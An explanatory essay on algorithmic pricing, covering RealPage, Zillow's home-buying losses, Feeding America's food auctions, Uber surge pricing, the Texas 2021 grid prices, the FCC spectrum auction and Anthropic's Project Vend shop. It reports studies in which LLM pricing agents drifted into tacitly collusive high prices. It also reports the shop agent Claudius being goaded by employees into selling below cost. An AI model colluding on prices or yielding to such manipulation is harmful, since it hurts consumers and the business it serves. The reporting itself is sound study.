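RealPage and the department announced a settlement in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, with limited exceptions. RealPage could still train its models on such data if they were at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases. The software could therefore learn how demand usually changes in winter, but could not use a nearby building's confidential rent cut from last week. RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *New limits for a rent algorithm*.

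Renters did get money from a separate class action, in which a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use the software. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court did not decide who was right. The settlements therefore don't establish how much the software raised rents, if at all.

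Defenders of such software say it helps landlords respond to demand. A landlord who sees only the enquiries at her own building may take months to notice that demand has fallen, and her flats stand empty in the meantime. Software that detects the fall sooner can recommend a lower rent to fill them. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found some support for this in American rental data. Rents at buildings that used pricing software rose more in booms and fell more in busts than rents at other buildings. But they also found evidence that the software led to coordination between landlords.

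Both findings can be true. Combining many landlords' data gives a better estimate of demand, much as Hayek thought prices did, but it also shows each landlord how little the others are competing. The federal settlement is meant to keep the first effect without the second. But under its terms, the software will respond more slowly when a market changes in a way that last year's data and public listings don't reveal.

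### High prices without an agreement

Pricing programs may not need confidential data to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple programs compete in a simulated market and learn by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs could see one another's past prices but had no other way to communicate. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs too for a while, and then prices gradually rose again.

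Undercutting a rival can be unprofitable if the rival responds by cutting its own price. Suppose two shops each earn 100 dollars a day at a high price. One cuts its price and earns 150 the next day, but its rival then matches the cut and each earns 60 a day for five days. Over the six days, the shop that cut its price first makes 450 dollars instead of 600. A pricing program can learn to avoid this loss without anyone telling it to cooperate.

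The programs in that experiment needed a very long period of trial and error, which would be expensive in a real shop, but language models need much less. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached high prices without any instruction to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went, and the agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war. The markets were simulated and had few sellers, so the results show that the problem is possible but not how common it is among real shops.

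This is difficult to address legally because American rules against price-fixing generally require an agreement. The RealPage settlement restricts the use of confidential data, so it would do little about programs that use only public prices.

### What a coordinated price still shows

A price that sellers have kept high is still evidence of what people will pay. In the rental example, a rent of 2,100 dollars shows that 92 households prefer paying it to living elsewhere. But such a price is poor evidence of scarcity. If an adviser to a city's housing department looked only at the rise from 2,000 to 2,100 dollars, it might conclude that the city was running out of flats, even though the number of empty flats in the building had risen from five to eight.

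Changes in the rent can be more informative than its level. If coordination adds a steady 100 dollars to the rent, rents still rise and fall with demand. But if the software also limits rent cuts, as the Department of Justice alleged, rents will rise more readily when demand grows than they fall when it shrinks. The adviser should then treat a steady rent as weak evidence that demand has held up, and check how long flats stay empty.

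An adviser should avoid treating ten landlords' rents as ten separate opinions about the market when one program recommended them all. Rents from landlords who don't use the program are a better check, though not a perfect one, because those landlords can charge more when their competitors do. None of this changes the rent a family looking for a flat this month has to pay, but it could be a good reason for a city to override the price when deciding how many flats to build.

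## Why did Zillow's home-buying algorithm lose money?

Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm's estimates to buy homes through its Zillow Offers service, then tried to resell them within months. This was riskier than making rent-setting software, which only recommends prices, so its maker doesn't lose rent when a flat stands empty. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021).

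*Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) describes how companies of this kind, known as iBuyers, work. A homeowner answers a few questions online and receives a cash offer in about a day. If she accepts, the company makes light repairs and puts the house back on the market. She avoids months of viewings and can move straight away.

To set an offer, Zillow had to estimate both what the house was worth now and what it would sell for later. Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, told investors on a call that the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). On the same call, Zillow (2021) said it had wanted to earn money as a market maker, by buying and reselling quickly, rather than by betting on house prices. It had aimed to come within 2% of breaking even on the homes.

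In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow's *Form 10-Q*, a quarterly filing with the US financial regulator, shows that its inventory grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later. With that many unsold houses, Zillow's profits depended on house prices, even if it didn't intend to bet on them.

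### How much did it lose?

Press reports give very different figures for the loss, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $304 million | Write-down of homes in the third quarter of 2021 |
| $328 million | Whole company's net loss in that quarter |
| $422 million | Home-buying division's loss before tax in that quarter |
| $569 million | Third-quarter write-down plus the most Zillow expected to add in the fourth |
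| $405 million | Write-downs for both quarters, as Zillow later reported them |
| $528 million | Whole company's net loss for 2021 |
| $881 million | Home-buying division's loss before tax for 2021 |

The last figure, from Zillow's February letter to shareholders (Zillow, 2022), is the best measure of what the home-buying business lost that year. It includes running costs such as staff and marketing as well as losses on the houses. Fortune (2022) gave the company-wide loss of $528 million, which is smaller because Zillow's websites and advertising made a $545 million profit.

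A write-down reduces the recorded value of homes that a company still owns, so it depends on a forecast of what they will sell for. In November, Zillow expected to write down another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. But homes then sold for more than it expected, and the actual figure was $93 million. (Adding this to the $304 million gives $397 million, not the $405 million in Zillow's letter. The letter also says the total was $160 million better than forecast, which fits the lower sum.)

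Zillow sold 8,353 homes in the fourth quarter and lost an average of $24,738 on each, before interest. That was about 6% of the sale price, or three times the margin of error Zillow had aimed for.

### How an estimate that is right on average loses money

Suppose a neighbourhood has equal numbers of homes worth $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000. They look the same in the data, so an algorithm values each at $300,000. That estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero across all the homes.

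Suppose a company offers all owners of similar homes 300,000 dollars, the average value of those homes. Owners of the best homes refuse because they know about features the estimate misses, such as a quiet street or new wiring. The other owners accept, so the homes the company buys are worth 290,000 dollars on average, and it loses an average of 10,000 dollars on each. This is adverse selection, and it happens even when the estimate is right on average.

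The business is possible only because some owners will accept a lower price to sell quickly. Suppose every owner will take $15,000 less than her home is worth for a quick sale.

| Offer | Homes whose owners accept | Average value of those homes | Company's gain or loss per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| $265,000 | Worst third | $280,000 | +$15,000 |
| $285,000 | Worst two-thirds | $290,000 | +$5,000 |
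| $300,000 | Worst two-thirds | $290,000 | −$10,000 |
| $310,000 | All | $300,000 | −$10,000 |

At 285,000 dollars, the company buys two-thirds of the homes and makes a small profit before its other costs. But if the algorithm's errors are twice as large, and homes it values at 300,000 dollars are really worth 260,000, 300,000 or 340,000, the same offer loses an average of 5,000 dollars a home. Any offer high enough to attract owners of the 300,000-dollar homes then loses money, so the company can safely buy only the 260,000-dollar homes.

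A hot market has a similar effect. If houses sell within a few weeks anyway, owners might give up only 5,000 dollars for a quick sale. In the original neighbourhood, an offer of 285,000 would then attract only the owners of homes worth 280,000. The algorithm would be just as accurate as before, but a profit of 5,000 dollars a home would become a loss of 5,000.

### The houses that algorithms can price

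Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, looked for these effects in records of house sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County near Atlanta. iBuyers bought about 6,000 houses there. They typically sold a house for about 5% more than they had paid, mostly because they paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar homes, or about $9,000 less on an average house. They also charged sellers fees at least as high as an estate agent's.

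The iBuyers preferred fairly new houses on modest plots, and bought none from the quarter of homes that were hardest to value from data such as size, age and location. They also avoided homes that were unlikely to sell within three months, although the owners of those homes probably had the most to gain from a quick offer. Among the houses they bought, they earned less on those that were harder to value. This fits adverse selection, since the owner of an unusual house knows things about it that are missing from the algorithm's data.

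Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the housing market and chose its settings to match the 2018 data, in which iBuyers had about 5% of sales. In the model, iBuyers' share fell to just above 1% if they could not tell homes with hidden problems from sound ones. It fell to nearly zero if they took 90 days to complete a purchase instead of 15, because sellers had no reason to accept a lower price for a slow sale. An iBuyer can therefore lose customers if careful inspections delay its purchases.

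Tomasz Piskorski, who co-wrote the study, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5% of a home's value can make iBuyers' market share collapse. That error is about as large as the 5% they typically earned between buying and selling. More accurate valuation would help, but even with perfect technology, iBuyers in the model handle no more than a fifth of sales, partly because a house stands empty while the company owns it.

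In the model, a company facing larger errors cuts its offers and buys fewer homes, so it mainly loses market share. Zillow kept buying, so it lost money. Homes were also selling faster, which worked against Zillow. Buchak and colleagues report that in June 2021 the typical listed home found a buyer within 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. When they simulated a market that fast, iBuyers' share dropped to almost nothing, and about 80% of the homes that looked sound to iBuyers had hidden problems.

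However, the study's data end before Zillow's large purchases, and it offers no explanation for why Zillow expanded when it did. The study shows that 2021 was a dangerous time to buy houses this way, but it doesn't show that adverse selection caused most of Zillow's loss.

### Forecasts, builders and managers

Zillow blamed forecasting. Barton said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Suppose the algorithm expects the price of a 300,000-dollar house to rise by 5% before resale, but it rises by only 1%. The company gets 303,000 dollars instead of 315,000. It falls 12,000 dollars short of its forecast even if the owner hid nothing about the house, and it makes the same mistake on every house it buys in the city at that time.

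Good evidence supports this explanation. Barton told investors that the forecasts had missed in both directions, whereas adverse selection should only make the homes a company buys worth less than it expects. Zillow's forecast for fourth-quarter sales also missed, this time because the company had become too pessimistic.

Bank of America analysts also found that the overpayment varied by city when they examined more than 300 homes that Zillow had for sale (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*). Hidden defects are presumably not concentrated in a few cities, so local forecasting errors or overly generous offers seem more likely causes. But the sample left out homes that Zillow had already sold, which may well have been its better purchases.

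Renovation delays made matters worse. Two weeks before the closure, Zillow paused buying and blamed a backlog caused by labour and supply shortages, according to Associated Press' *Zillow to stop home-flipping amid pricing 'unpredictability'*. Waiting two more months for a builder makes a house more expensive to hold and means the company has to forecast its price further ahead. But delays probably don't explain most of the loss. Zillow attributed the $304 million write-down to paying more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It completed 39% more renovations in the following quarter but still lost nearly $25,000 on each home it sold, because it could not change what it had paid.

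Amit Seru, who also worked on the study, puts more of the blame on managers. He told Kiger that Zillow entered the business late and tried to win market share by buying unusual houses. For standard houses, he said, it started to bid more than its own algorithm predicted they were worth. If so, people at Zillow overrode the algorithm as well as the sellers, and a better algorithm would not have prevented the loss. But Seru is an outside observer, and Kiger doesn't say how Seru knew what the algorithm had predicted.

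The table of offers shows why managers might miss such a mistake. If they raise the offer from $285,000 to $310,000, the company buys 50% more homes, which looks like success for several months. It finds out only when it resells the homes that a $5,000 profit on each has become a $10,000 loss.

Forecasting errors and high offers probably did more damage than hidden defects. In the 2022 version of their paper, Buchak and colleagues estimate that a typical hidden problem costs only $1,490 in the easily priced homes that iBuyers chose. That matters to a company with thin margins, but it is a small part of a $24,738 loss. Defects may have cost more in the unusual houses that Seru says Zillow bought. High offers and adverse selection are hard to separate, because an owner is most likely to accept when the company has overvalued her house.

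### The other home buyers

Other iBuyers also used algorithms, but they appear to have reduced their purchases in late 2021 while Zillow was still expanding. This suggests that Zillow's decision to keep growing contributed a lot to its losses. Still, buying more cautiously did not make the business an obvious success. Redfin, another property company, closed its home-buying service in 2022.

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer in the study, is still operating but has struggled to make money. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue fell 43.7% from a year earlier, to $883 million, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026). Its operating loss grew from 0.8% of revenue to 16.3%. Its shares fell 13% to $1.56 on 6 November, the day after it reported third-quarter results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies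 (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026).

These figures suggest that fairly accurate valuations are not enough to make the business profitable. A company that buys fewer homes in a difficult market, as the study recommends, has fewer sales to cover its staff and other fixed costs. The figures therefore don't show that Opendoor's algorithm misprices houses.

Competition between iBuyers can also turn small errors into large losses. Suppose a house is worth $300,000. Opendoor always estimates this correctly, while Zillow's estimate is equally likely to be $280,000 or $320,000, and each company offers its estimate. The owner takes the higher offer, so Zillow buys only when its estimate is too high. It loses $20,000 on every house it buys, even though its estimates are right on average. An Opendoor co-founder made a similar argument about Zillow on Twitter, according to Value the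 Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint*, although a competitor had an interest in saying so.

### What Zillow could have learned from its sellers

Zillow's algorithm learned from the market prices of houses that had already sold. The house it was valuing had no market price, because nobody had yet put it up for sale and let buyers walk through it. Zillow therefore overrode the owner's knowledge of her own house rather than a market price, so its failure was not a victory of market prices over an algorithm.

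Each owner's answer gave Zillow some of that knowledge. In the neighbourhood with three kinds of home, the algorithm values a house at $300,000 and offers that amount. If the owner accepts, the house is worth $290,000 on average, and if she refuses, it is worth $320,000. An adviser should therefore estimate what a house is likely to be worth if its owner accepts, and base the offer on that lower figure.

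The share of owners who accept Zillow's offers is also an early warning that it is paying too much. Owners answer an offer long before the company learns the resale price, which takes months. In the third quarter, Zillow bought about three homes for every one it sold, so it made most of its purchases before it knew what the homes would resell for. If acceptances in one city rise from two-thirds to nearly all, the offers there have probably become too generous, and the company can lower them before buying more houses.

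The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether Zillow was overpaying. It can be high because owners have become more eager to move, and it can hold steady while offers become unprofitable. In the table, two-thirds of owners accept whether the offer is 285,000 or 300,000 dollars, but only the lower offer makes money. Zillow could have tested for overpayment by offering slightly less to a random sample of owners. If nearly all of them still accepted, it was paying more than it needed to. It could also have compared its first resales in each city with the algorithm's forecasts before buying more homes there.

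## What happened when allocators introduced prices or suppressed them?

Feeding America, the largest American charity fighting hunger, passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005, a food bank that turned down a truckload lost its turn just as if it had accepted, so food banks often took food that others needed more. Feeding America therefore learned much less from their choices than Zillow could learn about a house from whether its owner accepted an offer. In 2005, Feeding America began letting food banks bid for food in an artificial currency. Events at Uber, on the Texas power grid and in American television have since tested how much a price adds to a calculation.

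### A currency for food banks

The economist Canice Prendergast helped design Feeding America's new system for allocating food. In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, Prendergast (2017) explains that the charity used to give each food bank a "Goal Factor", based roughly on how many poor people lived in its area. The food bank that had received the least food relative to its Goal Factor was first in the queue. When a donor offered a truckload, that food bank had four to six hours to say yes or no. If it said no, the charity called the next one.

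The old rule allocated food as its designers intended, with a food bank that had a 1% higher Goal Factor receiving 1.01% more food. But the rule counted every pound of food as equal and did not account for what food banks already had. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of their food and knew little about the rest, which came from local shops, manufacturers and distributors. It once offered potatoes to a food bank in Idaho that already had a warehouse full of them.

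Under the new rule, the Choice System, each food bank gets a budget of "shares" in proportion to its Goal Factor. Food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads twice every weekday. The highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America returns the spent shares to all the food banks, again in proportion to their Goal Factors. If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 1% of the total Goal Factor gets 100 of them. Prendergast wanted winners to pay the second-highest bid, as under Vickrey's rule, but other members of the design group preferred something simpler.

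The bids showed that food banks would give up 49 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of cereal, because they already had so much produce from other donors that more of it was worth almost nothing to them. Neither supermarket prices nor a count of poor people would have revealed this. About 5% of loads had a negative price, meaning that a food bank received shares for taking something nobody wanted, often fizzy drinks.

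If headquarters had asked food banks what they needed, one that wanted cereal could have understated its stock. With shares, a food bank that exaggerates its need for cereal has fewer left to spend on everything else.

### How the system protected poorer food banks

Many food bank directors distrusted the idea. "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," John Arnold of Western Michigan told Prendergast near the start. The directors feared that bidding in dollars would favour food banks in rich areas, which can raise more money. Budgets based on poverty removed that problem. The same problem arises when a market price allocates heating oil between rich and poor households.

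The directors also worried about small food banks with only a few staff. Feeding America lets them borrow shares without interest and repay with at least half of the shares they receive each night. In 2008–2011, about 11% of winning bids used credit. Small food banks can also bid jointly and split a truckload. Because bids are sealed, a large food bank gains nothing by having an employee wait to outbid everyone at the last minute. Feeding America also set up a committee to hear complaints of unfairness, but no food bank had asked for a hearing by the time Prendergast wrote.

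Some food banks have generous local donors, and the designers wanted to direct food away from them. An early draft, Prendergast (2016), explains why they didn't use statistics to identify these food banks. Whenever somebody proposed a measure, such as the number of large food companies nearby, directors could name a food bank close to a big distributor but still short of food. The designers instead put a 10% tax on food that food banks resold through the system, because a food bank with food to sell probably had enough.

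Well-supplied food banks also left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Food banks that concentrated on the cheaper foods received 66% more of those foods than under the old rule, and 10% more of the expensive ones. Arnold became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

### How much did bidding help?

*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the new allocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the new system caused all of the increase.

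In *Choice by Design*, Altmann made a separate estimate from the bids of 165 food banks between 2014 and 2017. He could not see their stocks either, so he inferred them from the bids. For example, a food bank that wins a load of pasta and then doesn't bid on pasta for two weeks probably has enough. He then simulated the old queue with the same food banks and found that switching from the queue to bidding was worth as much as adding 105 tons a day to a supply of 320 tons.

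He also simulated systems between the two, to see which features mattered.

| Change from the old queue | Gain, in tons of food a day | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Offer each load to every food bank, not just about ten | 17 | 16% |
| Let food banks bid for each load as it arrives | 38 | 36% |
| Auction many loads at the same time | 50 | 48% |

Nearly half of the gain therefore came from letting food banks compare many loads before choosing. Altmann could not simulate a daily list of available food without a currency, so it is unclear whether such a list would have achieved the same gain. The split is also uncertain, since the gain from bidding could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 66 tons.

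In the simulations, about 12% of food banks tended to do worse under the new system, although no single food bank's loss was statistically significant. These food banks had apparently benefited from the queue by accepting whatever others refused.

In Altmann's model, changes in food banks' stocks account for 93% of the variation in bids that other factors leave unexplained. An AI adviser with reliable, live data from every warehouse might therefore predict much of what the bids reveal. Food banks would still have to report honestly, and neither study compared bidding with a planner that had such data.

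Bids don't show whose need is greatest when everyone is short of the same thing. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank that wanted baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted the programmes that usually provide it. A truckload went to a food bank in New York for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had. The New York food bank may have won because it had more hungry babies to feed or because it had saved more shares. Prendergast says the currency works partly because a food bank that misses out today can wait for the next load, but babies can't wait long for formula.

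### Twenty-six minutes without surge pricing

Uber's software sets its fares and raises them above the normal level when there are too few drivers for the people who want rides, which Uber calls surge pricing. Early on 1 January 2015, at one of the busiest times of the year, a technical fault stopped surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes. Fares fell from 2.7 times the normal level to normal.

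Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, in *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, report that riders quickly took all the available cars and most people who then asked for a ride didn't get one. Uber's summary of the paper adds that the expected wait rose to eight minutes. It also says that 25% of requests went unfulfilled, which contradicts the paper.

Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Chris Nosko, an economist at the University of Chicago, was not paid by the company but relied on it for data and help.

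They compared the failure with a concert at Madison Square Garden that March, when surge pricing was working. After the concert, up to four times as many people as usual opened the app, and up to twice as many drivers as usual were nearby. Fares reached 1.8 times normal. The share of requests that ended in a ride did not fall, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes.

The fault removed the surge price without changing how many people wanted to go home, so it is useful evidence that a sudden drop in price can leave many people without a ride. It is weaker evidence about drivers, because it also destroyed the data on how many stayed on the road. At the concert, some drivers may have come because they knew when it would end, regardless of the fare.

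Requests after the concert also rose less than app openings. Hall and colleagues take this as a sign that the rides went to the people who valued them most, while others waited or found another way home. But some people who closed the app may have needed a ride just as much and been unable to afford one.

### Who gains from surge pricing?

If Uber had to charge the same rates all year, they would differ from the rates in force during those 26 minutes, because Uber would probably charge more on quiet days to have enough cars on busy ones. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) uses a model based on Uber's data to compare surge pricing with such a uniform price.

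Surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15% of what riders paid. Riders gained 3.57%, while drivers lost 0.98% and Uber lost 0.50%. On a $12 fare, riders gained about 43 cents and drivers lost about 12 cents. Riders at every income level gained. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

Castillo (2020), an earlier draft, explains why riders can gain from a price that sometimes doubles. A uniform price that is too low does more damage than one that is too high, because when few cars are free, drivers travel a long way to each pickup and complete fewer trips. Uber would therefore set a uniform price above the average surge price. Surge pricing lets it charge less most of the time, which helps riders and hurts drivers. Uber accepts lower profits in the short run, perhaps because satisfied riders keep using the app.

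According to the draft, Castillo measured people's reactions to prices by using the rounding in Uber's multipliers, which could produce different fares in two almost identical situations. The data came from Houston in spring 2017, when Uber had no competitor there, and several Uber employees helped with the project. The estimates changed a lot between the draft and the published paper, with the gain to riders, for example, falling from 5.25% to 3.57%. The pattern of who gained and lost stayed the same, so it is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

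The South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* describes a study of drivers in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, in which part-time drivers gained from surge pricing by choosing the best hours, while full-time drivers earned less.

In Britain, Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%, so a higher fare meant higher pay for the driver. Since 2023 it has set fares and drivers' pay separately. If a fare rises from £20 to £40 but the driver's pay stays at £15, the rider learns that cars are scarce, but the driver has no extra reason to come.

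In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. After the change, Uber's median share of fares rose to 29%, and it took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. Drivers' average hourly pay, counting waiting time, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation.

Drivers' experience also became less useful. A statistical model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to relearn the pattern.

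The study can't isolate the effect of the new pricing because demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time. The drivers in the study had volunteered their data through a campaign group, so they may have been unhappier with Uber than most drivers.

### The price of power in a Texas winter storm

In February 2021, a winter storm left Texas with far too little electricity. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), ordered power cuts to prevent a total grid collapse. The cuts reached about 20 gigawatts and affected about 4 million consumers, according to S&P Global.

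ERCOT's software calculates a wholesale price from the supply and demand it measures. If customers want 70 gigawatts and power stations can produce only 50, ERCOT disconnects enough customers to remove 20 gigawatts of demand. The software then measures 50 gigawatts of each, so it calculates a price as if nobody had lost power. *Pub. Util. Comm’n of Tex v. Luminant Energy Co*, the Supreme Court of Texas' summary of the later court case, identifies this failure to account for the power cuts as the flaw.

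On 15 and 16 February, the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission, ordered the price raised to the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. This was also the commission's estimate of what a megawatt-hour was worth to customers who lost it. By that reasoning, power should cost $9,000 per megawatt-hour for as long as ERCOT was cutting people off, so that anyone who could do without it would stop using it.

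ERCOT ended the last of the power cuts it had ordered at 11:55 p.m. on 17 February but kept the price at the maximum until the morning of the 19th. Potomac Economics, the market's independent monitor, said the commission's order required the high price to end with the power cuts. ERCOT had instead told the market that the emergency would continue. London Economics International, a consultancy, made a preliminary estimate that the average price would have been below $1,000 by 18 February under the ordinary rules.

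The monitor calculated that the extra 32 hours added $16 billion to the market's costs, as Mondaq reported. About $1.5 billion of this went to power stations for energy that nobody needed or produced. The $16 billion does not measure total harm, because much of what buyers overpaid went to sellers, and some companies were both buyers and sellers.

Some sellers also lost money. Suppose a power company has promised to deliver 1,000 megawatt-hours at $30 each, but its plant freezes when the market price is $9,000. It has to spend $9 million on power that it sells for $30,000. Vistra, the parent company of the generator Luminant, lost at least $1.6 billion in the storm, partly because it had to buy electricity to keep its promises and partly because gas was so expensive, according to The Texas Tribune (2023).

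In March 2021, the commission refused to correct the prices. Its chair, Arthur D'Andrea, called correcting them "dangerous" because companies had made complicated private deals based on the original prices, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

Luminant challenged the orders. The Texas Court of Appeals struck both down in *Luminant Energy Company LLC v. Public Utility Commission of Texas* (2023), but the state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2024. Its ruling, *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC*, held that the commission had acted within its authority. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the legal goal of market-based prices must sometimes yield to grid reliability, and that the commission could correct the prices but didn't have to.

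The court decided who had the power to set the price, not whether $9,000 was the right one. The ruling also doesn't show how much the orders helped, since a frozen power station can't produce more at any price. The case for overriding the software's price was still strong during the power cuts, because the formula left out a shortage that everyone could see, but it was much weaker once the cuts had ended.

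Texas has since made the emergency decision a standing rule, so the price goes to the maximum whenever ERCOT cuts customers off. *Court Rejects Billion-Dollar Legal Challenge to PUC Rates During Winter Storm Uri* (Curriden, 2024) also covers a challenge to that rule.

### Bids for television channels

In 2016 and 2017, the Federal Communications Commission bought channels from television stations and sold them to mobile phone companies. Mobile companies needed the same block of frequencies across the country, so many stations that didn't sell would have to move to other channels. BloombergQuint's *To Improve Wireless Networks, Auction the Airwaves* (2017) explains that the stations might then interfere with one another.

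The commission knew from things like distance and transmitter power which stations would interfere, but it did not know how much money each owner would accept to give up a channel.

Suppose three neighbouring stations would interfere with each other on the same channel, and only two channels remain. Staying on the air is worth $2 million to the first station, $5 million to the second and $9 million to the third. The commission offers each of them $12 million to close and gradually lowers the offer. At $9 million, the third station drops out of the auction and keeps broadcasting. At $5 million, the second does the same. The first station now can't fit on either channel, so the commission stops lowering its offer and pays it $5 million.

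The station that closes is the one whose owner values broadcasting least, although the commission never learns exactly how much she values it. Her decision is also easy, because she should stay in the auction as long as the offer is above $2 million, whatever the other owners do. If the offer falls below that, she can leave and keep broadcasting.

Milgrom and Segal (2019), who advised the commission, prove in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that auctions of this kind give each bidder a reason to be truthful, and that a group of bidders can't all gain by misreporting together, as they can under the Vickrey rule. But the proofs assume that each bidder has a single, simple offer to make. If one company owned both the first and second stations, it could withdraw the second at $8 million, and the commission would have to pay $8 million for the first instead of $5 million.

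Checking whether stations fit becomes very hard when there are thousands of them. Even 30 stations with three possible channels each have about 200 trillion arrangements. The commission's program used shortcuts to avoid trying them all, but it sometimes ran out of time. When it did, the auction treated the station as impossible to fit and stopped lowering its offer to that station. The commission might therefore pay too much, but it would never promise a station a channel that didn't exist. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues draw lessons for AI from the project in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*.

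Mobile companies' bids showed that they valued the channels at $19.3 billion or more, while the stations that sold accepted about $10 billion. The channels seem to have moved to users who valued them much more. But a station's bid reflects its owner's profits, not what viewers lose when it closes. Milgrom and Segal also found in simulations that the design was quick and efficient and kept prices low. Such simulations rely on assumptions about what each station is worth to its owner, because the auction was designed to keep the winners' values private.

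### Where the knowledge came from

| | From prices or bids | From computation | From a rule about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food banks | Which foods each one lacks | Each food bank's Goal Factor | Poorer areas get more shares, and small food banks get credit |
| Uber | Who will pay more, and which drivers will come | How many riders and drivers are in each area | None, so richer riders can outbid poorer ones |
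| Texas | What power stations will accept to run | Which stations should run, and the flawed price | Everyone's lost power has the same value, $9,000 |
| Television | What a channel is worth to a station or a mobile company | Which stations can share a channel | No station has to sell, and those that stay get a usable channel |

Computation worked best for television interference, where the regulator already had the physical facts and stations couldn't change them by misreporting. In Texas, ERCOT's formula left out the power cuts, even though ERCOT had ordered them itself and knew how large they were. The missing fact was therefore neither local nor tacit, and more data would not have helped until somebody changed the formula.

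Either Texas price could have misled an adviser that deferred to it. Just before the first order, the adviser might have followed the software's price and told a factory to keep running while homes nearby had no power. On 18 February, it might have followed the $9,000 price and told the same factory to stay shut after the power cuts had ended. It could have found either mistake by checking whether ERCOT was cutting customers' power at the time.

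The fairness rules also affect how well a price reflects need. A bid of 40,000 shares for baby formula is better evidence of need than a fare of 2.7 times the normal level, because Feeding America gives poorer areas larger budgets, whereas some Uber riders are richer than others. A city deciding how many night buses to run on New Year's Eve should therefore also count the people who opened the app, saw the price and closed it.

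## How do language models behave when they handle prices?

An AI system can depart from a market price without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an agent that runs a shop sells bottled drinks for $1 when they cost $1.50. It may never have looked up the cost. It may have found the supplier's quote of $36 a case but assumed that a case holds 48 bottles instead of 24. Or it may have known the right cost and thought that charging more would be unfair to customers. The shop loses 50 cents a bottle whichever explanation is true, but the agent deliberately overrode the market price only if it thought a higher price was unfair.

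### A shop that sold below cost

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products. It lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the experiment's second phase, reports that employees had goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

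Anthropic's report on the first phase described how Claudius ignored costs, competitors and demand. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. A price search could have prevented the mistake with the cubes, but customers had already told Claudius about the free drinks and the $100 offer, and it didn't act on either.

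### Better models or better checklists?

The shop did much better in the second phase, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic had replaced the original model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had also given Claudius an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers.

Because the models and the tools changed together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But Anthropic lists as one of the most effective changes a rule that Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The old model might well have avoided some of its losses by following the same procedure.

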